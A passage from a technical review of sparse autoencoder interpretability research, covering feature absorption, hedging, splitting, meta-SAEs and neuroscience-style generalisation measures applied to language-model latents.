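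Anders and colleagues also ran a version in which 75% of inputs had only one feature. More SAEs found the true features, but many still did not, and no learning rate or penalty strength was reliably better. The L1 penalty can't explain these failures. If the network stores the features as before, the average penalty is 0.63 for latents along the feature directions and 0.77 for latents along the diagonals. The true features have the lower penalty whenever more than about 22% of inputs have a single feature. Till noticed in the comments that many of the SAEs had also missed the best solution in the equal-strength case, and suspected that such tiny SAEs get stuck in local minima. Some of the mixing in this experiment therefore probably happened because training failed to minimise the loss.

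### When one feature implies another

Text also has many nested features, such as "dog" and "labrador". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied these using four features at right angles in 50 dimensions, all with strength 1. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. The SAE had four latents and a weak L1 penalty.

When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. Chanin and colleagues then let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was present, while keeping feature 1's overall frequency at 5%. The latent for feature 0 did not activate when feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 added both features' directions to the reconstruction. This is feature absorption, which Dorrell's stability condition predicts for nested features. The SAE still recovered features 2 and 3 perfectly.

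A short proof shows why the loss favours it. Let $w_p$ be the direction of the parent (feature 0) and $w_c$ that of the child (feature 1), and let $\delta$ between 0 and 1 measure the degree of absorption. The parent's latent has encoder direction $w_p - \delta w_c$ and decoder direction $w_p$. The child's latent has encoder direction $w_c$ and decoder direction $w_c + \delta w_p$. When both features are present, the parent's latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the child's at 1, so the reconstruction is

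$$(1-\delta)\,w_p + (w_c + \delta w_p) = w_p + w_c .$$

This is exact for every $\delta$, while the L1 penalty on these inputs falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises. The proof does not constrain the length of the decoder directions. If they must have length one, the penalty falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, the same 29% reduction as for "red triangle".

Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary a little, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength, and did not fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. The weak activity corrects for the child's latent, which can add the two directions only in a fixed proportion. Partial absorption can also occur without strict nesting. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both. Separate latents would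 pass Dorrell's pairwise test on these data, but training still produced a mixture.

A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, showed the same pattern with twelve features. It was limited to two active latents per input, but the stated frequencies give an average of 2.14 active features, so training slightly favored using fewer latents.

### The first letter of a word

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Chanin and colleagues chose a property they could label with certainty, the first letter of a token. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, prompts that show example words with their first letters and end with a word whose first letter the model has to supply. They trained linear probes for the letters on the residual stream at that last word and tested them on held-out words. They then looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection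 of SAEs for the model, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000.

None of the SAEs had letter latents that matched the probes. At low L0, these latents rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right ones, and at high L0 the reverse was true.

One SAE at layer 3 has a latent that fires on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A latent that responds to variants of the word "short" fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Chanin and colleagues switched off each latent in turn and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect, but the effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from its decoder before switching it off.

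So the model uses the same direction for "short" as for other words beginning with S, while the SAE splits the first-letter property between two latents. This is good evidence that the exception for "short" comes from the SAE rather than the model.

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues begin with the latent that best predicts a letter. They add further latents as long as each raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splits, such as separate latents for capital and lower-case L. They then take the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the chosen latents are silent. A word counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest causal effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent. The effect is a difference between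 the model's scores for the right letter and the average wrong one. The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{cases of absorption}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}} .$$

The study plots these rates but gives no overall figure. They rise with width, fall with L0, vary a lot between letters and show no clear trend across layers. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public SAEs and the L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on other small models. The metric probably underestimates the problem, because it does not count partial absorption or cases where several latents share the letter's direction. It also works only up to layer 17, because after that the model moves the letter information to a later token.

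### More latents than features

In the absorption toy model, the SAE had as many latents as there were features. *Broken Latents* (2024), a follow-up post by members of the same team, tested an SAE with eight latents on four independent features, each present on 20% of inputs. Two latents died, two learned the same feature, and one learned to fire only when features 0 and 1 were both present. When it fired, the separate latents for those two features stayed silent. Till predicted this kind of conjunctive latent, and it appeared here even though the two features were independent.

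This was the only latent that represented a combination of features. Four features form six pairs, each occurring on 4% of inputs, so by the earlier arithmetic a latent for any pair would lower the L1 penalty. Instead, training left two latents dead and another redundant. An SAE with spare latents therefore does not necessarily use them all for combinations, even though the penalty favors doing so.

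The team repeated the experiment with a tied SAE, whose encoder and decoder must use the same directions. It recovered all four features, and the four spare latents died. The same happened when one feature was the parent of two others. Tying probably helps because the code for combinations described earlier requires different encoder and decoder directions. The team did not train a wide untied SAE on nested features.

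Tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B still showed signs of absorption, most likely because SAEs for language models have too few latents.

### Fewer latents than features

A narrow SAE has to leave some features out. *Broken Latents* describes SAEs with five latents trained on 20 independent features of different strengths and frequencies. Both the tied and the untied SAE recovered the five features that matter most for reconstruction and ignored the rest. But when one of the ignored features became the parent of two recovered features, the tied SAE's latents for those two each took on part of the parent's direction.

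Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this effect and isolated it in an SAE with a single latent. The data had two features at right angles, with feature 1 present on 25% of inputs. When feature 2 occurred independently, on 20% of inputs, the latent learned feature 1 exactly, and the decoder's constant bias took on the average contribution of feature 2. When feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, on a fifth of the inputs containing feature 1, the latent mixed in some of feature 2. Its component along feature 2 was about a quarter of its component along feature 1, in both the encoder and the decoder.

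This proportion follows from the reconstruction error. Suppose a tied latent points at an angle $\varphi$ from feature 1 towards feature 2. Its squared error is $\sin^2\varphi$ when feature 1 is alone, which happens on 20% of inputs, and $1 - \sin 2\varphi$ when both are present, which happens on 5%. The expected error is smallest when

$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2 \times 0.05}{0.20} = 0.5 ,$$

so $\varphi$ is about 13 degrees and the second component is 0.24 times the first. Representing two features imperfectly gives a lower error than representing one perfectly.

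Sparsity pressure doesn't cause hedging, and raising the L1 penalty did not remove it from nested features. Chanin and colleagues also let feature 2 occur without feature 1, making it present on 20% of inputs with feature 1 and 10% of inputs without it. The SAE's single latent then mixed the two features under a weak penalty but not under a strong one, because a mixed latent also fires on feature 2 alone, which adds to the penalty. When they reversed the two percentages, the latent took on a negative component of feature 2 at every penalty they tried. An SAE with two latents recovered both features exactly in both cases.

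Widening an SAE thus reduces hedging but increases absorption. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, training it further, and training an unextended copy on the same text. If the old latents had contained parts of features missing from the dictionary, their decoder directions should lose those parts once the new latents represent them. In SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, the old latents' directions shifted towards or away from the new latents more than chance would explain. The shift was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below but was present even at 65,536. In one example, the old latent whose direction lost the most to a new latent for web-page stylesheets was a latent for "rel", the HTML attribute used to link them.

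That measure doesn't compare directions with known features, so it can show that the old directions depend on the dictionary's width, but not that the new ones are correct. It would also miss most conjunctive latents, because adding a latent for "red triangle" can change when the "red" and "triangle" latents fire without changing their decoder directions.

### Too few active latents

Even an SAE with a latent for every feature can fail to recover them if its L0 is wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used five features at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each was present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0, the average number of features present, was two. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others.

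A BatchTopK SAE with five latents recovered all the features when its L0 was 2. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started another SAE from the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of feature 0. They took on a negative amount when the correlation between features was −0.4, and none when the features were uncorrelated. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the features.

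Reconstruction error again causes the mixing. If two features often occur together but the SAE can use only one latent, a latent that combines one feature with part of the other recovers more of the activation than a latent for one feature alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, in a small SAE without biases, mixing two features lowers the error if they ever co-occur. This seems to conflict with the lack of mixing at zero correlation, where features still co-occur by chance, but a bias probably explains the difference because it can account for the average of a feature that is unrelated to the others.

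In a larger test, they used 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11:

| L0 of the SAE | Result with 50 latents |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent affected, especially those for common features |
| 11 | All features recovered |
| 18 | Many features recovered, other latents mixed |

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. An SAE trained with its L0 decreasing from 20 to 11 recovered the features, but one trained with its L0 increasing from 2 to 11 kept many of its errors.

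The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. With 25 latents for the 50 features, the SAE did best near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present in an input on average. Even then, its latents contained parts of the other 25 features.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. In the toy data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0, because latents that mix features share components. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers restricted to a few latents also did best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so on this evidence their latents are mixtures. The estimate is rough, because for one layer of Gemma-2-2B the similarity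 was almost flat over a wide range of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the method mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong.

### Mixed directions and AND-like firing

Few of these errors are conjunctive latents. A latent's decoder direction can combine two features even though its encoder responds to only one of them. Such a latent can be told apart from a conjunctive one by how it responds when each feature appears without the other. In the table below, A and B are features of strength 1 at right angles, and all decoder directions have length 1. In the rows on absorption, A is the parent feature and B is the child.

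| Latent | Response to A alone | Response to B alone | Response to both | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised, for A | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| Conjunctive | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | A + B |
| Hedged, mostly A | 0.97 | 0.23 | 1.20 | A, with some B |
| Absorption, parent's latent | 1 | Never occurs | 0 | A |
| Absorption, child's latent | 0 | Never occurs | 1.41 | A + B |

The hedged latent mixes features linearly, since its response to both features is the sum of its responses to each. A bias or threshold can remove its weak response to B. In *Broken Latents*, a mixed latent's activations formed four separate peaks, including weak ones where only the omitted parent was present. A conjunctive latent would not have activated there.

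When feature strengths vary, the diagonal latents that Anders and colleagues found are not conjunctive either. For example, if a red triangle has red at 0.9 and triangle at 0.3, the SAE can reconstruct it exactly from diagonal directions only by activating "red triangle" at 0.85 and "red square" at 0.42, although no square is present. These latents form a rotated set of axes, so the label "red square" describes a latent's direction and doesn't mean that the latent fires only on red squares.

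Absorption is harder to classify. The child's latent fires on the same inputs as a latent for "parent and child" would, because the child never occurs without the parent. But in the toy model, its encoder depends only on the child's direction, so it would also fire on an artificial activation containing the child alone. The parent's latent follows the wrong rule, because it fires only when the parent is present without the child.

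These errors affect detection and steering differently. A hedged "red" latent still detects red squares, but steering with it also adds a little of some other feature. Steering with a "dog" latent affected by absorption doesn't add other features, but the latent misses labradors.

### Outcomes by condition

The table below summarizes the toy experiments. "Matched" means that the SAE has as many latents as there are features, and that its L0 or penalty is not deliberately wrong. The SAEs in the last two columns also have as many latents as features. Results are for untied SAEs except where tied ones are mentioned.

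| Features | Narrow | Matched | Wide | L0 too low | L0 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Most important features recovered | Recovered | One conjunctive latent and one duplicate; a tied SAE recovers all | No mixing at 1.8 instead of 2 | Not tested in these studies |
| Correlated | Hedging, though a strong L1 penalty can prevent it for positive correlations | Recovered if the correlation is moderate; partial absorption if it is nearly total | Not tested in these studies | Hedging, in every latent if L0 is far too low | Some latents mixed, many correct |
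| Hierarchical | Hedging between parent and child | Absorption | A tied SAE recovers all; untied not tested in these studies | Absorption at 2 instead of 2.14 | Not tested in these studies |
| Always co-present (one colour and one shape on every input) | Not tested in these studies | Mixed directions at almost every penalty | Not tested in these studies | Not tested in these studies | Not tested in these studies |

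The most important missing experiment is training a wide, untied SAE on correlated features. In that setting, a latent for a pair of features would improve sparsity the most, and the SAE would have a spare latent for it. The experiment would therefore most directly test whether a "red triangle" latent appears alongside the "red" and "triangle" latents or replaces them.

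## Can the latents found in language models be broken into smaller parts?

Researchers have no known features to check latents against in a trained language model, but they can train SAEs of different widths on the same activations and compare the SAEs.

### One base64 latent becomes three

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 latent in a dictionary of 512 latents trained on their one-layer transformer, and it seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. Their dictionary of 4,096 latents had three base64 latents. One fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern the researchers recognized only after noticing that the latent responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. A dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more.

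This is feature splitting, which looks like what the sparsity argument predicts, although narrower latents are not always conjunctive. "Digit in base64" is conjunctive, like "red triangle", because digits appear in all kinds of text and base64 contains other characters. "Base64 that encodes text" is more like "labrador", which does not combine "dog" with a separate property that a cat could also have. A dictionary can therefore split "dog" into a hundred breeds without any of the new latents being conjunctive.

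The days of the week are a clear example of a latent splitting into more specific ones. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained SAEs of several widths on GPT-2 small. According to a reply in the comments on their post, one weekday latent in the SAE of width 768 splits into latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on at width 49,152. The weekday latent's direction is close to the average of the directions for single days. Because the days are alternatives within a category, this split is not evidence that the weekday latent combines separate features.

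Splitting is also weak evidence about the model, because Dorrell showed that the SAE's objective splits nested categories regardless. Shi and colleagues add that split latents can score better on the objective even when the true features have no coarse and fine levels. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also supports this by comparing transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, with a method that decomposes the model's weights instead of its activations. The transcoders kept using more latents as their dictionaries grew, and a further check confirmed that they were splitting old latents rather than finding new features. With the weight-based method, the number of components that fire at least once per million tokens levelled off at 6,500 to 7,000, even when more were available. Some of those components could still represent combinations of features,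 but the continued splitting into finer units seems to come from the activation dictionaries.

One possible remedy is to trust only the latents that remain as SAE width grows. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) derives this test from assumptions about how models store features. Under those assumptions, a small SAE recovers the most common atomic features, and every larger SAE keeps them and adds rarer ones. The base64 latent fails the test because three others replaced it. Passing would be weaker evidence, because a latent for a very common combination of features might also appear at every width.

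Bricken and colleagues did find something closer to conjunction. Latents at one dictionary width could both split and merge to form those at the next, so their relationships did not form a tree. Small dictionaries had some latents for a token in any context and others for a context with any token. Larger dictionaries had latents for a specific token in a specific context, such as the many latents for "the" described earlier. The token and the context clearly occur without each other, so these latents are conjunctive, whether or not the model also represents the pairs.

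### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) made the comparison systematic in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). To test whether SAEs find such a set, they used eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8. The widths doubled from 768 to 98,304, and each SAE had an L0 of about 40. They also used two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

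SAE stitching adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent has added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE probably represented the same information already, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

Testing every set of latents this way would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sort them with a shortcut. For each latent $i$ in the larger SAE, they find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one:

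$$s_i = \max_j \cos\big(w_i^{\text{large}},\, w_j^{\text{small}}\big).$$

Latents with a low $s_i$ are "novel", and the rest are "reconstruction latents", which re-express what the smaller SAE already had. The cutoff is 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. Bussmann and Leask, who had described the method earlier in their post, call the choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. Their results for adding single latents from the SAE with 1,536 latents to the one with 768 show how well it works:

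| Latents from the larger SAE | Number | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Nearly all the novel latents improved the smaller SAE. Almost a third of the reconstruction latents did too, so a latent labeled "reconstruction" can still contain something new.

One novel latent fires on "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE, a latent for words like "suggest" and "note", has a cosine similarity of only 0.35. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the cutoff. Chance differences between training runs therefore can't explain so many novel latents, which means the smaller dictionaries are incomplete.

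Leask and colleagues swapped reconstruction latents instead of adding them. They linked each latent in the larger SAE to all the latents in the smaller one that exceeded the cutoff, then exchanged each linked group as a whole. Single swaps usually increased the error slightly but almost always lowered L0, which fits the idea that many of these latents exist to increase sparsity. By adding the novel latents and then swapping the linked groups, they could move in small steps from one SAE to the next, up to a width of 12,288.

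Some reconstruction latents had several parents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues interpret this as a sign of composition, with "blue" and "square" combining into "blue square". An even mixture of two perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, which is barely above the cutoff for GPT-2. An even mixture of three has a similarity of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even though it contains nothing new. At most a few latents in the table can be of this kind, because adding one should raise the error, and only 29 novel latents raised it when added. With the cutoff of 0.4 for Gemma, a latent could have as many as six perpendicular parents.

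A latent with several parents isn't necessarily a combination of them. If two latents in the smaller SAE point in similar directions, a latent in the larger SAE can be close to both by lying between them. Leask and colleagues allow for this by describing such latents as an interpolation or composition. They give examples of latents with several parents but don't count them, so stitching shows that some latents may be composed but not how many.

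### Taking "Einstein" apart

Their second method is aimed directly at atomicity. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It never sees text or activations. Leask and colleagues trained one on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, with 2,304 meta-latents of which about four are active for each direction. A decoder direction $w_i$ thus becomes a short sum

$$w_i \approx \sum_k a_{ik}\, v_k ,$$

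where $v_k$ is the direction of meta-latent $k$ and $a_{ik}$ is zero for all but a few $k$.

The latent for Albert Einstein breaks into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby breaks into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. The latent for the Android operating system breaks into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

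Overall, the meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions, which is a lot for such a small dictionary. If the directions had nothing in common, a meta-SAE that copied 2,304 of them and ignored the others would explain about 5%. But about 45% of the variance remains unexplained, so the listed parts do not fully account for the Einstein latent.

Leask and colleagues also checked whether the parts make sense. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The four wrong options described random latents, so matching the rough topic would often have been enough.

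The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from a small SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE reconstructed the decoder directions only slightly worse. So latents in a wide SAE are roughly sums of latents from a narrow one.

There is also some causal evidence that the parts can act separately. In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier account of the method, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) tried to edit GPT-2's knowledge of Tokyo. Switching off the "Tokyo" latent and switching on the "Paris" latent changed the predicted country, continent, language and currency together. Exchanging only some of the meta-latents could change the language to French and the currency to the euro while Tokyo stayed in Japan. However, the researchers found the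 successful edits by trying every combination of meta-latents, and the test covered just three cities. Some edits also had no sensible explanation, such as one in which a meta-latent for words ending in "-us" helped to move Tokyo to France.

### Shared directions without conjunctions

Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in wide SAEs are often compositions caused by the sparsity penalty. Their results show that the decoder directions share parts, but it is much less certain that this makes the latents conjunctive.

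Suppose a model really does have seven features for the days of the week, and stores them along similar directions because they affect its predictions in similar ways. Bricken and colleagues thought that such tight clusters of true features were likely. If each pair of directions has a cosine similarity of 0.5, a single meta-latent along their average accounts for 57% of the squared length of every one:

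$$\frac{1 + 6 \times 0.5}{7} \approx 0.57 .$$

That is slightly more than the published figure, even though this dictionary is exactly right and contains no conjunctive latents. A reader of the 2024 post raised a similar worry, that someone might be able to train a lossy meta-SAE even on an ideal SAE. One reply was that the latents of an ideal SAE would share no structure for a meta-SAE to find. That is true only if the model's own features are unrelated to each other, which is part of what the experiment was meant to find out.

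A meta-SAE also has its own assumptions. Its L0 of four leads it to represent each decoder direction as a sum of about four parts, and, like an ordinary SAE, it is under pressure to merge parts that often occur together. Its results also depend on its width. Given the nine directions for coloured shapes, a meta-SAE with six meta-latents could recover the three colours and three shapes perfectly, while one with nine could copy the nine directions without decomposing them. The training data also affect the results, because every decoder direction counts once, however rarely its latent fires. For these reasons, Bussmann and colleagues did not claim to have found the true atoms, and thought that meta-latents might be about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width.

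Part of the structure that latents share comes from the SAE, not the model. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses meta-SAEs with a quarter as many meta-latents as latents. At the largest width, the meta-latents explained 55% of the variance for BatchTopK SAEs but 42% for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once. If all the shared structure came from the model, changing how the SAE is trained should not remove so much of it. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, adds a training penalty for latents that are easy to decompose.

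The bigger gap in the inference is that, as in the toy experiments, a combined decoder direction does not make a latent conjunctive. A latent that fired whenever "German", "scientist" and "famous" were all present would fire on Max Planck, whereas the Einstein latent fires on references to Einstein. Its direction contains "German" and "scientist" presumably because the model recalls those facts when it reads the name, and one active latent can then supply them all instead of several. That is still a failure to factorise, since the general latents for Germans and scientists may fire more weakly or not at all when Einstein appears. But it is closer to feature absorption than to the "red triangle" case, because every reference to Einstein is a reference to a German scientist. The first letters in the decompositions of "Einstein" and "rugby" fit this reading, since the "short" latent also carried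 a first-letter direction.

Leask and colleagues ran two tests that depend on when latents fire. The first measured how well the best single latent detects a broad property, such as the language of a text. If wide SAEs replaced general latents with narrower ones, detection should get worse as width grows. The effect of width instead varied across the eight datasets and showed no regular pattern. The second test switched off the latents most relevant to one class and measured whether a linear probe for that class lost accuracy while the probes for other classes kept theirs. Performance on this test tended to fall with width, though not steadily. The test switched off at most 50 latents, so ordinary splitting could cause this decline by spreading each class over more than 50.

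### Latents that fire together

Another sign of a factorised code would be that latents for different properties often fire on the same token, which never happens in a purely conjunctive code. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024), in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, looked for groups of latents that fire together in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. For GPT-2 they used the same family of SAEs as Leask and colleagues, with widths up to 49,152, and for Gemma they used the Gemma Scope SAEs.

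They counted how often each pair of latents fired on the same token and compared this with the rate for independent latents, which is the product of the two separate rates. Some latents fire on so many tokens that they coincide with everything, so Clarke and colleagues scored each pair by its Jaccard similarity:

$$J(i,j) = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which both fire}}{\text{number of tokens on which at least one fires}} .$$

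They then drew a graph with a link for each pair and removed the weakest links until no connected group had more than 200 latents. Most latents ended up alone, and the rest formed clusters, many with an obvious theme.

The best example of factorised behaviour is a cluster of eight latents at layer 0 of GPT-2. Seven of them fire on one day of the week each. GPT-2 has different tokens for "Monday" with and without a space in front, and the "Monday" latent fires on both. The eighth latent also fires, at about the same strength, when the space is missing. Eight latents therefore cover fourteen kinds of token, where a conjunctive code would need fourteen latents. The eighth latent's role is visible only when it is examined alongside the other seven. Alone, it looks like a second latent for Tuesday, because most of the text that activates it strongly contains that word.

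Even this code is only partly factorised, because the months form a similar cluster in the same layer with its own latent for a missing space. A fully factorised code would use one such latent for days, months and every other word. Whether a space comes first is also a simple property of the token itself, which one would most expect to find in layer 0. Clarke and colleagues found other clusters of this shape in layer 0. In one of them, a shared latent separates British from American spellings, and in another, a shared latent separates "German" from "Germans".

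A cluster of latents at layer 12 of Gemma fires on the word "of" in phrases of quantity. One latent is active in every case, and others respond to "some of" and "all of". Phrases in between activate both, in proportions that match their meaning: "many of" activates the "some of" latent more strongly, and "almost all of" the "all of" latent. The SAE can therefore represent these phrases without a separate latent for each. This SAE had 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 80. In another SAE of the same width with an L0 of 22, a similar cluster formed much more distinct categories. This is only one comparison, but it holds width fixed, and the sparser SAE was less compositional.

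Latents can also fire together when the input doesn't combine separate properties. In one GPT-2 cluster, different latents respond to "how" in a question and "how" as a matter of degree, as in "how difficult this is". Phrases that could be read either way activate both. Since the two readings are alternatives, the joint activity seems to reflect uncertainty about which is meant more than a combination of the two.

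Clarke and colleagues found that latents fire together less often in wider SAEs, and that the clusters are smaller. Some of the drop in co-firing is due to width alone. With about 30 active latents per token, the average pair fires together roughly 4,000 times less often at a width of 49,152 than at 768, whatever the latents mean. Comparing each pair with the rate expected for independent latents accounts for this, and wider SAEs still had fewer pairs above that rate. Cluster sizes are harder to interpret because the cutoff for weak links differs between SAEs.

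Fewer pairs above the expected rate could mean that the wide SAEs have become more factorised, because latents for unrelated properties should fire independently. The measure would then fail to detect the improvement. If ten equally common colours and ten equally common shapes combine freely, "red" and "triangle" have a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.05, and the step that removes weak links could easily separate them. But latents for combinations would also reduce joint firing, because a single latent would replace each pair. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a narrow SAE may have separate latents for "red" and "circle" because it has no room for anything finer, and that a wide one could learn "red circle". One of their GPT-2 clusters uses five latents to track how far a character is from the start of the last part of a web address, over about ten positions. A wider SAE could give each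 position its own latent, in which case the composition would reflect the dictionary's size rather than how GPT-2 stores position.

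## What do shattering and generalisation tests measure, and what would they show?

We can test whether a dictionary uses the same latents for "red" on triangles as on squares by keeping the colour fixed, changing the shape, and checking whether the latents that signalled red still do. This is more direct than looking at decoder directions and joint firing, which don't settle the question. Neuroscientists run similar tests on recorded neurons. The tests need only labelled conditions and a linear classifier, so they also work on SAE latents.

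### Why brains might mix properties

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, studied mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex. Mixing makes a neuron hard to label, but it increases what the neurons downstream can do. Suppose a downstream neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and responds when the sum passes a threshold, which makes it a linear classifier. If its inputs code colour and shape separately, the sums for the four objects always satisfy

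$$\text{red triangle} + \text{blue square} = \text{red square} + \text{blue triangle}.$$

The neuron therefore can't respond only to red triangles and blue squares, because both sums on the left would have to be above the threshold and both on the right below it. Adding one input that fires only on red triangles breaks the equality and makes this response possible.

Mixing also has a drawback. *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off* (Barak, Rigotti and Fusi, 2013) describes a trade-off between responding differently to similar inputs and responding consistently to noisy versions of the same input. The balance depends on how sparsely the mixing neurons fire. A review of insect smell, *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (2024), considers the sparse extreme in a fly with 2,000 mixing neurons. If each odour activated a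 single neuron, the fly could encode at most 2,000 odours, would miss an odour whenever its neuron failed, and could not generalise between similar odours because their responses would not overlap. An SAE with one latent per combination of features would likewise have too few latents and no overlap between similar combinations.

Consistency under noise doesn't show that a code is factorised, though, because a "red triangle" latent could respond reliably to red triangles in every kind of sentence and still not respond to red squares.

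Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, developed measures of generalisation to new combinations. On each trial, two monkeys saw one of four pictures and had to release a button or keep holding it. For two of the pictures, the correct choice earned a reward. After every 50 to 70 trials, the correct action reversed for all four pictures without warning. Context (the set of rules in force), action and reward each had two possible values, giving eight conditions. Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, and treated each condition's average firing rates as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. For an SAE, each axis is a latent and each point is the average code for one condition.

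### Shattering dimensionality

A dichotomy is balanced if its two groups contain equally many conditions. For $m$ conditions there are $\tfrac12\binom{m}{m/2}$ balanced dichotomies, so eight conditions have 35. Three of these correspond to the properties themselves, such as red against blue, and most of the others are arbitrary groupings that nobody would name. Shattering dimensionality (SD) averages over all of them:

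$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{35}\sum_{D} A(D),$$

where $A(D)$ is the accuracy of a linear classifier on dichotomy $D$, measured on trials that were not in its training set. Bernardi and colleagues also describe SD as the number of dichotomies that a linear classifier can separate. This version replaces $A(D)$ with 1 if the separation is complete and 0 if it isn't, and the result can look very different.

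High SD means a linear readout can produce many different responses from the same code. It doesn't show that the code represents "red" the same way in different objects.

### Cross-condition generalisation

Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) tests this by withholding whole conditions from the classifier. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (2024) explains it with coloured shapes. A classifier learns to tell triangles from circles using only red objects, and its score on blue objects is the CCGP for shape. In general,

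$$\mathrm{CCGP}(D) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{S \in \mathcal{S}} \text{accuracy outside } S \text{ of a classifier trained on } S,$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ contains the allowed choices of training conditions. With eight conditions, Bernardi and colleagues trained on three from each side of the dichotomy and tested on the remaining two. This can be done in 16 ways.

Ordinary cross-validation is an easier test because every condition appears in both the training and the test data. Just after the picture appeared, a classifier trained this way decoded context from neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but the CCGP for context was at chance. The neurons carried information about context, but the classifier had to learn it separately for different conditions. In the interval before the picture, the CCGP for context was 0.07 to 0.11 lower on trials where the monkeys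 went on to make a mistake than on correct trials, but ordinary decoding accuracy did not differ significantly.

CCGP can fall below chance. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) trained a classifier to tell left from right using neural activity related to a person's own position in a game. The classifier scored 0.73 on the position of the prey the person was chasing and 0.32 on the position of other prey, which the neurons coded along a similar axis but in reverse. An SAE latent that fired on red triangles and blue squares would have the same effect, because a colour classifier trained on triangles would get every square wrong. Averaging such a result with a successful one gives a figure near chance, so researchers should report the score for each choice of training conditions separately.

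### Parallelism

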